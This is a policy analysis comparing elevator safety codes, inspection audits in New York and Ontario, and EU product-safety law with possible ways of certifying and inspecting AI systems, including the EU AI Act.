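This account comes from Jim Coaker, a former chair of the code committee, and George Gibson, who chaired its mechanical design group for 30 years. They give the committee considerable credit, and parts of their story deserve caution. They write that the top floors would have been "virtually unusable" at 700 feet per minute. Ignoring acceleration, a 1,000-foot ride takes 86 seconds at that speed and 50 seconds at 1,200 feet per minute. Slower cars also carry fewer people per hour, which matters in a tall building, but an extra 36 seconds does not make a floor unusable. Coaker and Gibson also credit the committee with aligning the city's rules with the national code of 1937, which came out six years after the building opened. New York's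 experience seems at least as likely to have shaped the national code. They give no date or results for the faster inspections.

The elevators could run faster than the law allowed, but a setting held them to the legal limit. The builders did not ask for an exemption, and the city did not hurry its code revision for them. The city treated the higher speed as something to inspect separately.

A shop could treat its refund agent the same way. The agent might be able to approve refunds of $1,000, but the software could cap them at $50 until an inspector had tested the agent at the higher amount. The cap would have to sit outside the model, where a customer's message could not change it. The comparison is weaker for abilities that no single number describes. An inspector who measures an elevator car running at 700 feet per minute knows that it is not also running at 1,200. A spending cap limits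 the money an agent can lose, but not what it tells customers or does with their data.

### Certifying a design the code did not foresee

Prescriptive rules can hinder a new design that is just as safe. Around 2000, elevator companies wanted to replace the usual steel ropes with thinner ropes, synthetic ropes or flat steel belts coated in plastic. The code did not provide for these, so the companies had to ask for permission one jurisdiction at a time.

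In response, the committee published A17.7 in 2007, which sets the performance rules that a manufacturer can choose for an unusual design. An accredited certification company reviews the manufacturer's analysis and checks the design against a list of essential safety requirements before certifying that it is as safe as A17.1 would make it. Earlier editions of A17.1 had only suggested that authorities recognize equivalent safety. The 2022 edition treats compliance with A17.7 as equivalent to compliance with A17.1.

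New designs can move from this special route to the ordinary code. In 2010 the committee published a standard for the new ropes and belts, and that year's edition of A17.1 referred to it. When the owners of the Empire State Building modernized its elevators in the 2010s, they could install flat belts under the ordinary code.

The weak point comes after certification. The certification company reviews the design, but inspectors have no standard procedure for a design that the prescriptive code does not describe. An inspector who arrives five years later therefore depends on the maintenance program that the elevator company wrote to guide inspections and tests. The 2016 Elevator World article that raised the idea of company-employed inspectors pointed out that this already lets the contractor write the process for checking its own equipment.

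A performance rule would suit AI in one respect, because methods change too fast for a detailed list of approved parts. But A17.7 works because its baseline is the prescriptive rules in A17.1, whose level of safety is known from decades of testing and accident records. Nobody has an equivalent baseline for a refund agent, let alone for an agent that writes software or handles medical records. The first AI code would have to set the required level of safety directly, for instance as a maximum rate of wrongful refunds, and justify that number.

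### Hydrolevel and the power to interpret

The most serious abuse of a consensus code on record involved boilers and reached the US Supreme Court in 1982 as *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. ASME also writes the boiler code, which nearly every state had adopted. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a smaller rival, sold a version with a time delay and had just won an important customer.

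John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME about cutoffs with a time delay. Hardin suggested changes to the draft. ASME's staff followed their usual practice and passed the letter to Hardin to answer. He wrote a reply warning that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level, and it went out on ASME's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

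The Court held, by six votes to three, that ASME was liable under antitrust law. ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. The majority reasoned that a body with so much influence over commerce should be liable for such abuses because it was best placed to prevent them.

Two people in the right positions could harm a competitor with a letter interpreting the existing code, without changing its text. The risk would be at least as great for an AI code, because terms such as "adequate oversight" would need constant interpretation and the people qualified to interpret them would often work for competing developers.

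ASME's present procedures make the same maneuver much harder. Under ASME's 2015 rules, an interpretation needs either a committee vote or the unanimous agreement of a special group of at least five people. No single interest may have a majority in the group that decides. An interpretation may not create a new requirement or endorse a proprietary device, and ASME must publish it. ASME staff and volunteers can still give informal answers, but they may not use ASME's interpretation letterhead and are supposed to label the answers as personal opinions.

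These rules handle formal conflicts of interest better than those that arise because the profession is small. In June 2024 Norman Martin joined the main committee as a voting member while working for the elevator maker Schindler. He had previously served on it as the head of Ohio's elevator section, according to Elevator World's *Schindler's Martin Joins ASME A17.1 Standards Committee* (2024). This is not improper, and a former regulator brings useful knowledge. ASME's rules require the committee to reconsider its balance when a sitting member changes employer. But they classify people by their present employer, so a regulator who hopes for an industry job later still counts as a regulator.

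### The price of a separate code

In a 2024 report for the Center for Building in North America, a nonprofit that studies building rules, Stephen Smith found that a new elevator costs at least three times as much in the United States and Canada as in other high-income countries. Most of the world follows European elevator standards or something close to them, but North America has its own code, so its buyers have fewer parts and suppliers to choose from. Smith blamed the high prices on this limited choice, as well as on a shortage of mechanics, restrictive work practices and rules that require larger cars.

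This criticism concerns safety as well as cost, because a rule that makes every elevator safer can still leave the public worse off. If a small apartment building can't afford an elevator, its residents use the stairs, where people fall, and someone in a wheelchair may not be able to live there at all. The code committee's accident records include people injured by elevators but not people who fall on the stairs in buildings where an elevator was too expensive.

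One reply is that A17.1 accounts for only part of the price. Building and accessibility rules determine much of the required car size, and labor agreements determine wages and who may do which work, so Smith's international comparison can't isolate the effect of the elevator code. The committee can also point to A17.7, which gives foreign designs a route to approval, and to the merger of its code with Canada's, which it and its Canadian counterpart completed in 2007.

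These replies reduce the code's share of the blame but don't remove it. A company with a proven European design still has to pay for North American certification, and merging the code with Canada's does little to open the market to European parts. The committee has considered costs to owners since at least 1937, when it advised against applying too many rules to old elevators. But it seems to have had less reason to consider the cost of new elevators, since manufacturers can pass that cost on to buyers, who have no association on the committee. An AI code could repeat the mistake if large developers helped write testing requirements that they could easily afford but small firms couldn't.

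### Slow revision and uneven adoption

The committee has taken longest to revise the code when elevator technology changed most. The fourth edition came out in 1937 and the fifth in 1955. The Second World War accounts for part of the gap, although the committee issued a supplement in 1942. After the war, automatic elevators began to replace those with operators, and the committee decided to rewrite the whole code. The rewrite took fifteen subcommittees and more than 150 people about nine years.

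The committee can also move quickly. From 1985 to early 1987 it published five supplements, about one every six months. Delay has some value too, because a rule written after more field experience is less likely to be wrong, and a mistake in a national code is repeated in thousands of buildings. That argument is persuasive for ropes, which behave the same way for decades, but weaker for AI models, because a rule based on two years of experience may describe models that developers have already withdrawn.

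Even a supplement every six months would not help if states took three years to adopt it. Governments could adopt future editions automatically, but then a private committee could change the law without any public official's approval, which is hard to recommend after Hydrolevel. As a compromise, the committee could update test methods quickly while legislatures or agencies kept control of the required level of safety.

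Adoption also does not guarantee enforcement. Brinkman and Grone report that some elevator authorities have fallen behind on inspections because they lack resources, and that in many cases the authorities lack adequate data on their own programs.

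## Elevator inspectors in New York City and Ontario

New York City has about 71,000 elevators and the province of Ontario about 65,600. In both places, government auditors have accompanied elevator inspectors and compared their work with the rules. The results give some idea of how a safety code works in practice after a government adopts it.

### What an inspector checks

New York City, like Colorado, requires an elevator to have an inspection and a safety test every year, and a harder test every five years. The periodic inspection is visual, and the Department of Buildings' *Elevator Periodic Inspection Checklist* (2022) lists roughly a hundred items to check in the car, the machine room, the shaft and the pit beneath it. The inspector marks each one satisfactory, unsatisfactory or not applicable. Some items are records, such as the maintenance log and the tags from earlier tests.

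According to the New York City Comptroller's *Follow-up Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’ Elevator Inspections* (2013), the yearly test (Category 1) runs the machinery with an empty car, and the five-yearly test (Category 5) runs it with a fully loaded one. The New York City Administrative Code's *Inspection and testing entities* requires at least three months between the yearly test and the periodic inspection, so someone looks at the elevator at two separate times each year.

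Under the New York City Department of Buildings' *Elevator inspections and tests, filing requirements, penalties and waivers*, an owner has 90 days to correct an ordinary defect but must correct a hazard immediately. The owner of an office or apartment building who never files the yearly inspection report owes $3,000 per elevator. The penalty for a missing five-year test report is $5,000.

Ontario inspects elevators less often than New York City does. The Technical Standards and Safety Authority (TSSA), a regulator funded by fees from the businesses it oversees, uses a statistical model to help decide how often to inspect. In its safety report for the year to April 2025, TSSA (2025) counted 10,034 periodic elevator inspections, but a separate appendix from TSSA (2025) lists 16,664. Even at the higher number, the average time between inspections would be about four years.

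### Who the inspectors are and who pays them

The usual credential for American elevator inspectors is Qualified Elevator Inspector, or QEI. ASME's *Standard for the Qualification of Elevator Inspectors* (2024) sets the criteria, and separate organizations examine candidates. One of them, the Qualified Elevator Inspector Training Fund, requires a high school diploma, five years of supervised work in the elevator trade and a passing exam score, according to its *Qualified Elevator Inspector Training Fund Certification Program Highlights*. The federal occupations database O*NET OnLine lists a QEI certification that inspectors must renew every year through continuing education.

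Under New York Labor Law Section 954, an elevator inspector needs a current QEI certification, or an equivalent that the state recognizes, to be licensed by the state. New York City rejects reports from anyone without that license, and its own license also requires a written exam and a background investigation. Manufacturers count 38 states, plus the District of Columbia, that license inspectors, according to *The Value of Industry Licensing* in Elevator World.

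The five years in the trade give inspectors the knowledge to judge a mechanic's work, but the drawback is that many will have learned the job at the kind of company they now check.

New York City requires elevator inspection agencies to be independent of the firms whose work they check. The agency that does the periodic inspection cannot be affiliated with the firm that maintains the elevator. When a category test needs a witness, the witness must come from an agency with no ties to the firm that runs the test or the firm that does the elevator work. An agency's owners, directors and inspectors must all be independent of any firm that provides related services to the elevator's owner.

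But the owner still chooses and pays the inspector. Until the end of 2021, the city hired private firms to do the periodic inspections. Since then, owners have had to arrange them, according to Apartment Law Insider's *DOB Issues Elevator and Boiler Inspection Updates*. The independence rule prevents a maintenance company from inspecting its own work, but an owner can still look for a lenient inspector.

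### Broken door locks in 1918 and 1919

Long before either city or province had today's rules, the field survey by Oakes and Dickinson tested whether door interlocks and contacts worked in ordinary buildings. They sorted the buildings by how heavily people used the elevators and whether anyone maintained them regularly. The two groups with heavy use compare as follows:

| Place | Failed, with regular maintenance | Failed, without regular maintenance |
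|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania outside Philadelphia | 10 of 149 | 36 of 313 |
| New Jersey | 19 of 845 | 53 of 350 |
| Philadelphia | 9 of 404 | 57 of 99 |
| New York City | 2 of 1,926 (downtown) | 50 of 229 (uptown) |

Overall, about 1% of the devices had failed in the maintained buildings and 20% in the others. Neglect did much less damage to lightly used elevators. In small shops, warehouses and similar places in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, where elevators also lacked regular maintenance, only 2 of 95 devices had failed.

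Oakes and Dickinson exclude 29 of the 57 Philadelphia failures from their final percentage because all 29 came from one group of buildings that the inspector had evidently overlooked. The table includes them. There is a good case for doing so, since overlooking buildings is one way an inspection system fails.

The survey also found a "marked difference" between places that strictly enforced their elevator law and those that did not. The paper does not name the states, but its counts suggest Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which both required interlocks. All 513 landings surveyed in Pennsylvania outside Philadelphia had one. In New Jersey, 559 of 1,466 landings did not, though some of the equipment there was older than the law.

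Enforcement seems to have gotten door locks installed but not maintained. About 9% of the Pennsylvania interlocks had failed, compared with 6% of the devices in New Jersey. The best results came from the office towers of downtown New York, where no law required interlocks but the owners paid for excellent maintenance.

People had switched off some working locks. Elevators with interlocks needed an emergency switch so that a car could still move during a fire or after a door circuit failed. In a separate check of 43 elevators in uptown New York, 279 of 504 landings had no working protection. At 148 of these, the lock worked but someone had thrown the emergency switch. Oakes and Dickinson recommended a switch that works only while the operator holds it down.

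The same thing could easily happen to an AI agent. Staff at an online shop might turn off a refund filter on a busy day and forget to turn it back on. An inspector would have to check which safeguards were running, because a list of installed safeguards would still include the filter.

### What the New York auditors saw

In 2017 New York City's Department of Buildings had 48 inspectors on staff and relied on private contractors for most yearly inspections. For a 2018 audit, the New York State Comptroller sent auditors and city inspectors to watch nine of the contractors' inspectors examine 12 elevators. The private inspectors missed violations in 11 of the 12.

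The most serious misses involved door restrictors, which keep people in a stalled car from opening the doors between floors. Three inspectors each failed to notice a defective restrictor. A fourth noticed one but left the elevator running because the inspector's company did not require a shutdown for that defect. City staff later took all four elevators out of service.

Better training might have helped the three who overlooked the restrictors, but it would not have fixed the other problems:

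- At four of the nine buildings, the inspectors skipped the top of the car or the pit. They said their companies prohibited such inspections, although the city's contract required them.
- One inspector saw a worn hoist cable but had no gauge to measure it.
- Two inspectors had signed certificates for 15 elevators that they had not yet inspected.

The auditors chose the 12 elevators by judgment, not at random, so 11 out of 12 can't be taken as the citywide rate. But the inspectors knew that auditors and city staff were watching, and they were probably no more careful on ordinary days.

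The New York State Comptroller found no evidence that contractors had done 6,741 of the 63,314 inspections due in 2016, or 8,087 of the 62,166 due in 2015. These counts are not based on a sample. In many cases the inspector came but could not get into the building. The city also had no records showing whether owners' inspectors had performed another 8,437 tests.

The city already knew about these problems. In 2010 its comptroller had reported a persistent backlog of inspections and poor follow-up when inspectors could not get in. By 2013 the department had carried out three of that audit's nine recommendations, partly carried out four, and ignored or not completed two. In a 2019 follow-up to the 2018 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported the same totals for that audit's recommendations. The department had re-inspected few of the elevators that ineffective inspectors had handled and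 had not adequately worked out why contractors missed so many inspections.

The switch to inspectors hired by owners, which came after these audits, addresses the problem of locked doors, because an owner who faces a $3,000 penalty has a reason to let the inspector in. The audits covered the older arrangement, so they can't show whether inspections are now more thorough. An owner who wants a quick pass may care even less than the city did about whether the inspector climbs into the pit.

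An AI inspector would need access to logs, settings and a working copy of the system, which a business can withhold less noticeably than it can lock an elevator machine room. It would make sense to follow New York's rule and require the business to arrange the inspection. An authority could still assign the inspector at random and bill the business.

### Ontario's two failure rates

In 2018, 82% of Ontario elevators failed their inspection. Five years earlier, the failure rate for elevators and escalators together was 75%. The main reason was that maintenance and safety work had not been done on time, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *TSSA Lacks Effective Licensing and Inspection Processes Required to Protect Public Safety* (2018). TSSA had repeatedly prosecuted one large maintenance company, which courts had fined more than $1 million. In the regions those cases covered, 93%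 of the company's inspected elevators still failed.

In the year to April 2025, 71% of the 10,034 periodic inspections in TSSA's main count ended in compliance and 28% in failure, with the rest unclassified. The drop in the failure rate from 82% to 28% is mostly uninformative, because TSSA changed what it counts as a failure.

In late 2019, TSSA reviewed its old inspection data and found that most of its inspectors' orders were administrative or not high-risk, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Technical Standards and Safety Authority* (2020). TSSA then began to refocus its inspections on high-risk problems. A failed inspection now means that the inspector found a high-risk problem, and the owner has 14 days to fix it before the inspector returns. When an inspector in Hamilton found in November 2025 that an elevator had no license on display, TSSA (2025) gave the owner three months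 to post it and said that nobody would come back to check.

Maintenance may also have improved, but these two percentages can't show that. The previous year's figure is a closer comparison. TSSA reported that 64% of passenger elevators passed that year, although the 71% covers every type of elevator. The appendix gives another figure for the year to April 2025, when 62% of 16,664 periodic inspections ended in "full compliance."

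The change of definition is sensible, since a missing notice and a faulty brake should not count equally. But when a regulator redefines failure shortly after a damning audit, it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether the audit did any good. TSSA could have avoided this by publishing results under both definitions for a few years. A regulator of AI systems will probably need to change its tests far more often, so it would run into this problem sooner.

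The 2018 audit also found weaknesses in TSSA's own work. The auditors watched an elevator inspector who used no checklist and recorded only violations, so no one could tell from a report with no violations whether the inspector had looked at every main part. TSSA had also renewed the licenses of more than 300 elevators that it had shut down as unsafe. It kept licensing and inspection records in separate computer systems, and nobody compared them. Since January 2020, the licensing system has blocked such renewals.

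Checking the inspectors was difficult too. Supervisors used to accompany each inspector at least twice a year, and in 2017 nearly every inspector received an almost perfect score. Since May 2019 supervisors have also reviewed two randomly chosen reports per inspector each month. Inspectors can predict these reviews less easily than accompanied inspections, but supervisors cannot learn from a report about a defect the inspector never saw. The New York auditors found the faulty restrictors because a second inspector was present at the same elevator.

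### Why so many failures lead to so few deaths

Elevators killed nobody in Ontario in the year to April 2025 but permanently injured five people. A sixth case was still under investigation. Over ten years the province recorded four deaths and 70 permanent injuries. In the 1910s, elevators killed about sixty people a year in Manhattan alone.

Failed inspections and injuries are not obviously correlated. In the year to April 2018, around the time the failure rate reached 82%, one person died and four suffered permanent injuries, the fewest permanent injuries of any year in the decade.

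One explanation is that many failures are lapses in paperwork. That was clearly true of the old 82%, and it may be partly true even of today's high-risk failures. In the year to April 2025, the most common high-risk order, with 558 cases, was for a missed yearly task on the door restrictor and missing records of it. The second most common, with 512 cases, concerned maintenance of the car's emergency system and its logbook, and another 439 orders concerned scheduled maintenance and unsigned logbooks.

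Still, a missing logbook entry can be more than a paperwork problem. It can mean that the mechanic did the work and forgot to sign, or that nobody serviced the door restrictor all year, and the inspector often can't tell which. New York's inspectors failed to check these same devices properly, and a broken one can let someone step out into an open shaft.

The bigger reason is probably that one defect is rarely enough to kill anyone. A broken restrictor does harm only if the car also stalls between floors and somebody inside forces the doors. Ropes are stronger than they need to be, and if one breaks anyway, the safety brake should catch the car. If three safeguards are each out of order in one elevator in ten, and the faults are independent, all three are out of order in one elevator in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

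But faults are not fully independent. If the same neglected tenth of elevators had all the faults, one elevator in ten would have every fault at once, instead of one in a thousand. The cluster of 29 broken interlocks in one group of Philadelphia buildings suggests that neglect is concentrated in this way. The problem might be worse for AI safeguards. If a shop's refund agent and the filter that checks it run on the same model, one cleverly worded message could make both fail.

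Inspection itself may also hold down the number of deaths. When an elevator fails inspection, the owner has to repair the defects the inspector found. Maintenance companies may also do more work because they expect inspections, though the 93% failure rate after the prosecutions suggests that some of them were not very concerned about failing. The injury reports offer a little evidence that inspection helps. All 52 people with non-permanent injuries in the year to April 2025 had been struck by elevator doors. In some cases the sensors had reacted too late or the doors had closed slightly harder than the code allows, and an inspector can catch both faults.

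None of these audits or safety reports isolates the effect of inspection, though. In Ontario, TSSA aims to visit risky sites more often, so frequently inspected elevators could have more accidents than the rest even if every inspection made them safer. Comparing New York elevators that were inspected with those that missed inspections has a similar problem, because owners who keep inspectors out may neglect their elevators in other ways.

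A fair test would choose elevators at random for extra inspections. Even then, deaths would be too rare to show whether the inspections worked. If TSSA had given extra inspections to a random half of Ontario's elevators for ten years, and they had made no difference, about two deaths would have been expected in each half. Researchers would have to count injuries or serious defects instead.

The case for inspection is therefore soundly reasoned but supported by fairly little measurement. Inspectors find dangerous defects, and owners would presumably leave some of them unrepaired without inspections. It is unclear from either place's records how many deaths yearly inspections prevent, or whether inspections every four years would prevent nearly as many.

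### Insurers as inspectors

Ontario's boilers seem at first to show what happens without a regulator. For almost twenty years, TSSA did little about some 65,000 boilers and pressure vessels. It said that insurers were inspecting them, but it did not know where the equipment was or whether the inspections were happening. Yet TSSA recorded no deaths and only four permanent injuries from boilers or pressure vessels in the ten years to April 2025.

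This is weak evidence that the equipment was safe without public oversight, because the insurers may well have been inspecting it properly. The records are also poor. TSSA logged four incidents in the year to April 2017 and 117 two years later, which suggests that earlier incidents went unreported.

Insurers' inspectors still do most of the periodic boiler inspections in Ontario, but they must now send TSSA a record of each one, which TSSA uses to issue certificates. TSSA also certifies the inspectors, examines uninsured equipment itself and audits the insurers. By May 2020 it had completed ten audits of insurers and four audits of the agencies that inspect for them. Oversight of repairs remains weak, because some owners start work without telling the insurer and some insurers do not inspect repairs at all.

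Insurers influenced elevator safety early on. In places where the state did little to enforce its interlock law in 1918 and 1919, owners often installed the devices because an insurance inspector had told them to. A large insurer also gave the Bureau of Standards a list of people who had tripped while entering or leaving elevators in 1919. Most had tripped when the car was within three inches of the floor, so a rule requiring cars to stop within three inches would have prevented only a minority of the accidents. The bureau could not have learned this from newspaper clippings about deaths.

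Some states still allow employees of insurers to work as elevator inspectors. The Missouri Code of State Regulations generally bars inspectors from having a direct financial interest in a company that makes or services elevators, but it allows employees of elevator insurers to be licensed.

An insurer makes an attractive inspector because it loses money when the equipment hurts someone, whereas an inspector whom the owner pays by the visit does not. But the insurer loses only what the policy covers, up to the policy's limit. If that limit is $10 million, a $1 billion accident costs the insurer no more than a $10 million one. The insurer can also protect itself by raising the premium or excluding the risk, without making anything safer. And where insurance is optional, as boiler insurance was in Ontario when the auditors looked in 2018, an owner can avoid the insurer's inspector altogether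 by going without it.

An insurer might be a reasonable inspector for a shop's refund agent. Wrongful refunds are frequent and fairly small, so the insurer could learn from its claims which safeguards work, much as the elevator insurer learned about tripping. It could demand the agent's logs before renewing the policy and charge less if a spending cap were enforced outside the model. It would have much less evidence about a new model with no claims yet, and its policy limit would weaken its incentive to prevent a catastrophe. A government that relied on insurers to inspect AI would have to make the insurance compulsory and audit the insurers, as Ontario eventually did with boilers. It would also need its own inspectors for systems that no insurer wanted to cover.

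## The EU AI Act: a product-safety system extended from lifts to AI

New York and Ontario put an elevator code into law and check each elevator against it. The European Union regulates elevators, which it calls lifts, by a different method, and its AI Act of 2024 applies that method to AI. The law sets essential requirements for what a product must achieve, and standards bodies write the technical detail. If a maker follows the standards, the authorities presume that the product meets the law. For some products, an independent organization called a notified body must also check compliance before the product reaches the market.

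### The method applied to lifts

One essential requirement of the European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), known as the Lifts Directive, is that a lift must not crush anyone, such as a mechanic on the roof of the car, when the car reaches the end of its travel. The directive calls for free space or a refuge there but gives no dimensions. Those belong in a harmonized standard, a European standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has accepted by citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 14, a lift that conforms to such a standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers.

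A technical committee of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, writes the lift standards. Using them is voluntary, as the European Commission explains, and a maker can choose another solution that meets the law. A17.1, by contrast, becomes binding once an American state adopts it. Following the European standards is still somewhat easier in practice, because a maker who departs from them loses the presumption of conformity and has to show by other means that the design is safe.

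A notified body must be involved in assessing lifts, according to the consultancy Euronorm. An EU country designates the body, which needs an accreditation certificate and must be independent of the lifts it assesses, according to a European Parliament summary of the Directive. But the company seeking approval generally picks and pays the body, much as New York owners pick and pay their inspectors.

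An evaluation reproduced by the legislation tracker Parltrack concluded that the Directive's predecessor worked properly and helped improve safety for passengers and maintenance workers. It also found that countries applied some requirements differently, notably the one on crushing.

The Directive governs a lift until it enters service, and each country decides how often it must be inspected afterward. The EU has therefore harmonized something close to the American acceptance inspection, but not the periodic inspection or the certificate that expires. The AI Act likewise focuses mainly on the stage before release.

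### An AI door controller in a lift

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An AI system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and requires an outside check.

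The Lifts Directive is one of those product laws, as Springlex's *Annex I List of union harmonisation legislation* shows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the list in July 2026. It moved machinery to a section where most of the AI Act does not apply directly but left lifts where they were.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) uses lift doors as an example. An AI system that times the closing of the doors and detects obstacles counts as a safety component, even if its only purpose is to make the lift efficient, because a malfunction could injure someone. The example is apt because many of Ontario's elevator injuries involved doors.

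The Omnibus came two months after these draft guidelines and narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or similar functions, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The door controller therefore remains high-risk. Software that only decides which car answers a call would probably fall outside the definition, provided that a failure could cause nothing worse than a long wait.

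A notified body will therefore have to check the door controller against the AI requirements as part of the lift's ordinary assessment. Bodies that already assess lifts can do this for now if their country has verified their independence and competence, among other things, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The Omnibus lists codes that define what each body may assess, with one code for AI in lifts and others for particular technologies, including generative AI. A body with expertise in brakes and door locks therefore can't assume it is also qualified to assess a trained network.

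The rules for lifts could still become lighter. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and can limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Most of the uses listed in Annex III need no outside check. The arrangements before release look like this:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
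| AI safety component in a lift | A notified body |
| AI safety component in a product whose own law allows self-assessment, such as some toys | The maker, if it applies harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements of both laws; otherwise a notified body |
| Biometric identification, biometric categorization and emotion recognition | The maker, if it applies harmonized standards in full; otherwise a notified body |
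| Hiring, exam grading and the other uses in Annex III | The maker |
| An online shop's refund agent | Nobody, because it is not high-risk |

Under the biometric rule, makers must have a notified body assess their systems while harmonized standards are missing. Once the standards exist, makers who follow them can assess their own systems, so finishing the standards will reduce outside checking.

The vendor of a hiring tool reviews its own documentation and quality management, declares that the tool complies and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on lifts. National authorities can investigate later. The vendor can also conclude that its tool is not high-risk, for instance because the tool only does preparatory work for a human decision. The vendor must document that conclusion, and an authority can overrule it.

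The AI Act's preamble justifies self-assessment as a starting point on the grounds that product-safety certifiers have little experience with risks of this kind. This concern has some merit. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts from German-speaking countries about methods for explaining a model's outputs. The interviews suggested that such methods help developers find faults but would do little for certification, which needs complete and correct information about a system. Still, an inspector can learn a great deal by testing a hiring tool on sample applications, without an explanation of its inner workings. A shortage of qualified certifiers is a reason to phase in outside checks, but the Act sets no date for extending them.

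A company that assesses its own AI system, such as a hiring vendor, also has no certificate that could expire. When a notified body certifies an AI system under the Act, the certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products and four years for Annex III systems, and the body must reassess the system before extending it. The Omnibus also applies the Act's periodic audits of quality management to makers of AI in products such as lifts.

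A list of uses also leaves gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, Samsami notes that software for assessing a bridge's condition is not high-risk, because the entry on critical infrastructure does not cover structures. Yet software that assigns work to the repair crew based on their individual behavior is high-risk. The refund agent is not high-risk because its likely harm is financial and refunds are not on the list. The shop mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI.

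### When an update needs a new assessment

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a substantial modification. It is a change after release that the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification, but for systems that continue to learn after release, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

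Schnurr (2026) works through cases on both sides of the line in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. The think tank that published the paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the line falls.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that estimates a surgical patient's risk of major complications and of dying within 30 days. The vendor recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. At the initial assessment, the vendor had described such recalibrations in a plan that named the type of data, the tests and a minimum accuracy for each age group. If the new version passes, the hospital can probably install it without a new assessment, because the purpose is unchanged and the vendor planned the change. Strictly, the exemption in Article 43(4) concerns systems that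 keep learning in use. An update that the vendor prepares and ships relies more on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition.

A retailer buys an AI tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion. It feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, which the original model never used, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. The tool's purpose has changed, and the new data and feature may affect its accuracy and bias. If the initial assessment did not cover these changes, they are very likely a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the provider of the altered tool. The original vendor generally has to hand over documentation and explain known limitations. Because hiring and promotion tools are self-assessed, the retailer would carry out the new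 assessment itself.

Many ordinary updates fall between these cases. The retailer might use a setting the vendor provided to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code. Or the vendor might replace the tool's general-purpose model with a newer one. In Schnurr's analysis, the answer for the new model depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated.

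In Colorado, installing a new elevator controller is a substantial alteration even if the owner planned it years earlier, because the state decides which changes count. Under the AI Act, the provider largely decides this itself, and Schnurr notes that it can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broader plan obliges the provider to assess more risks, but for a self-assessed tool, no outsider has to agree that the assessment was adequate. The hospital's plan is more trustworthy if a notified body reviewed it, as one usually would for a medical device of this kind.

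Recalibrating the hospital's risk score can also affect other systems that use it. One suggests doses of anesthetic, and another monitors patients on the ward and sets off alarms sooner for those at high risk. After the recalibration, the same score may describe a different group of patients, so the ward system could miss someone whose condition is getting worse, even though nobody has changed that system. An elevator inspector tests the doors, controller and brake together as one machine, but each of the hospital's systems has its own vendor and its own assessment.

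The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list that EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reprints. Schnurr suggests that they should include examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Such examples would bring the AI Act closer to Colorado's approach.

### Late standards

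American elevator engineers wrote a code before states adopted it, whereas the EU passed its AI law, with fixed starting dates, while the standards were still being prepared. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides in a Council of the European Union document. The first high-risk requirements were due to apply that same month, so companies would have had no time to use the standards even if the committee had met the new deadline.

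JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, drafts the standards. Normally, a draft goes out for comment and then to a formal vote. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to speed up the process. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary rule under which a draft that does well at the comment stage can skip the vote, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version. ASME's committee, in contrast, has to answer objections before it approves a rule. The European shortcut saves months, but companies may build their systems around a standard with faults that reviewers have already identified.

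EN 18286, the first standard written to support the AI Act, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers quality management, or how a company organizes its work, so a company could follow it carefully and still produce an inaccurate system. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft open for comment in May 2026. The draft cybersecurity standard opened for comment that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its planned publication date.

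JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, according to a fact sheet on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. The figure of 18 overstates progress because it includes background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. Even EN 18286 did not create a presumption of conformity on publication. The European Commission first reviews each standard against the Act and then decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*.

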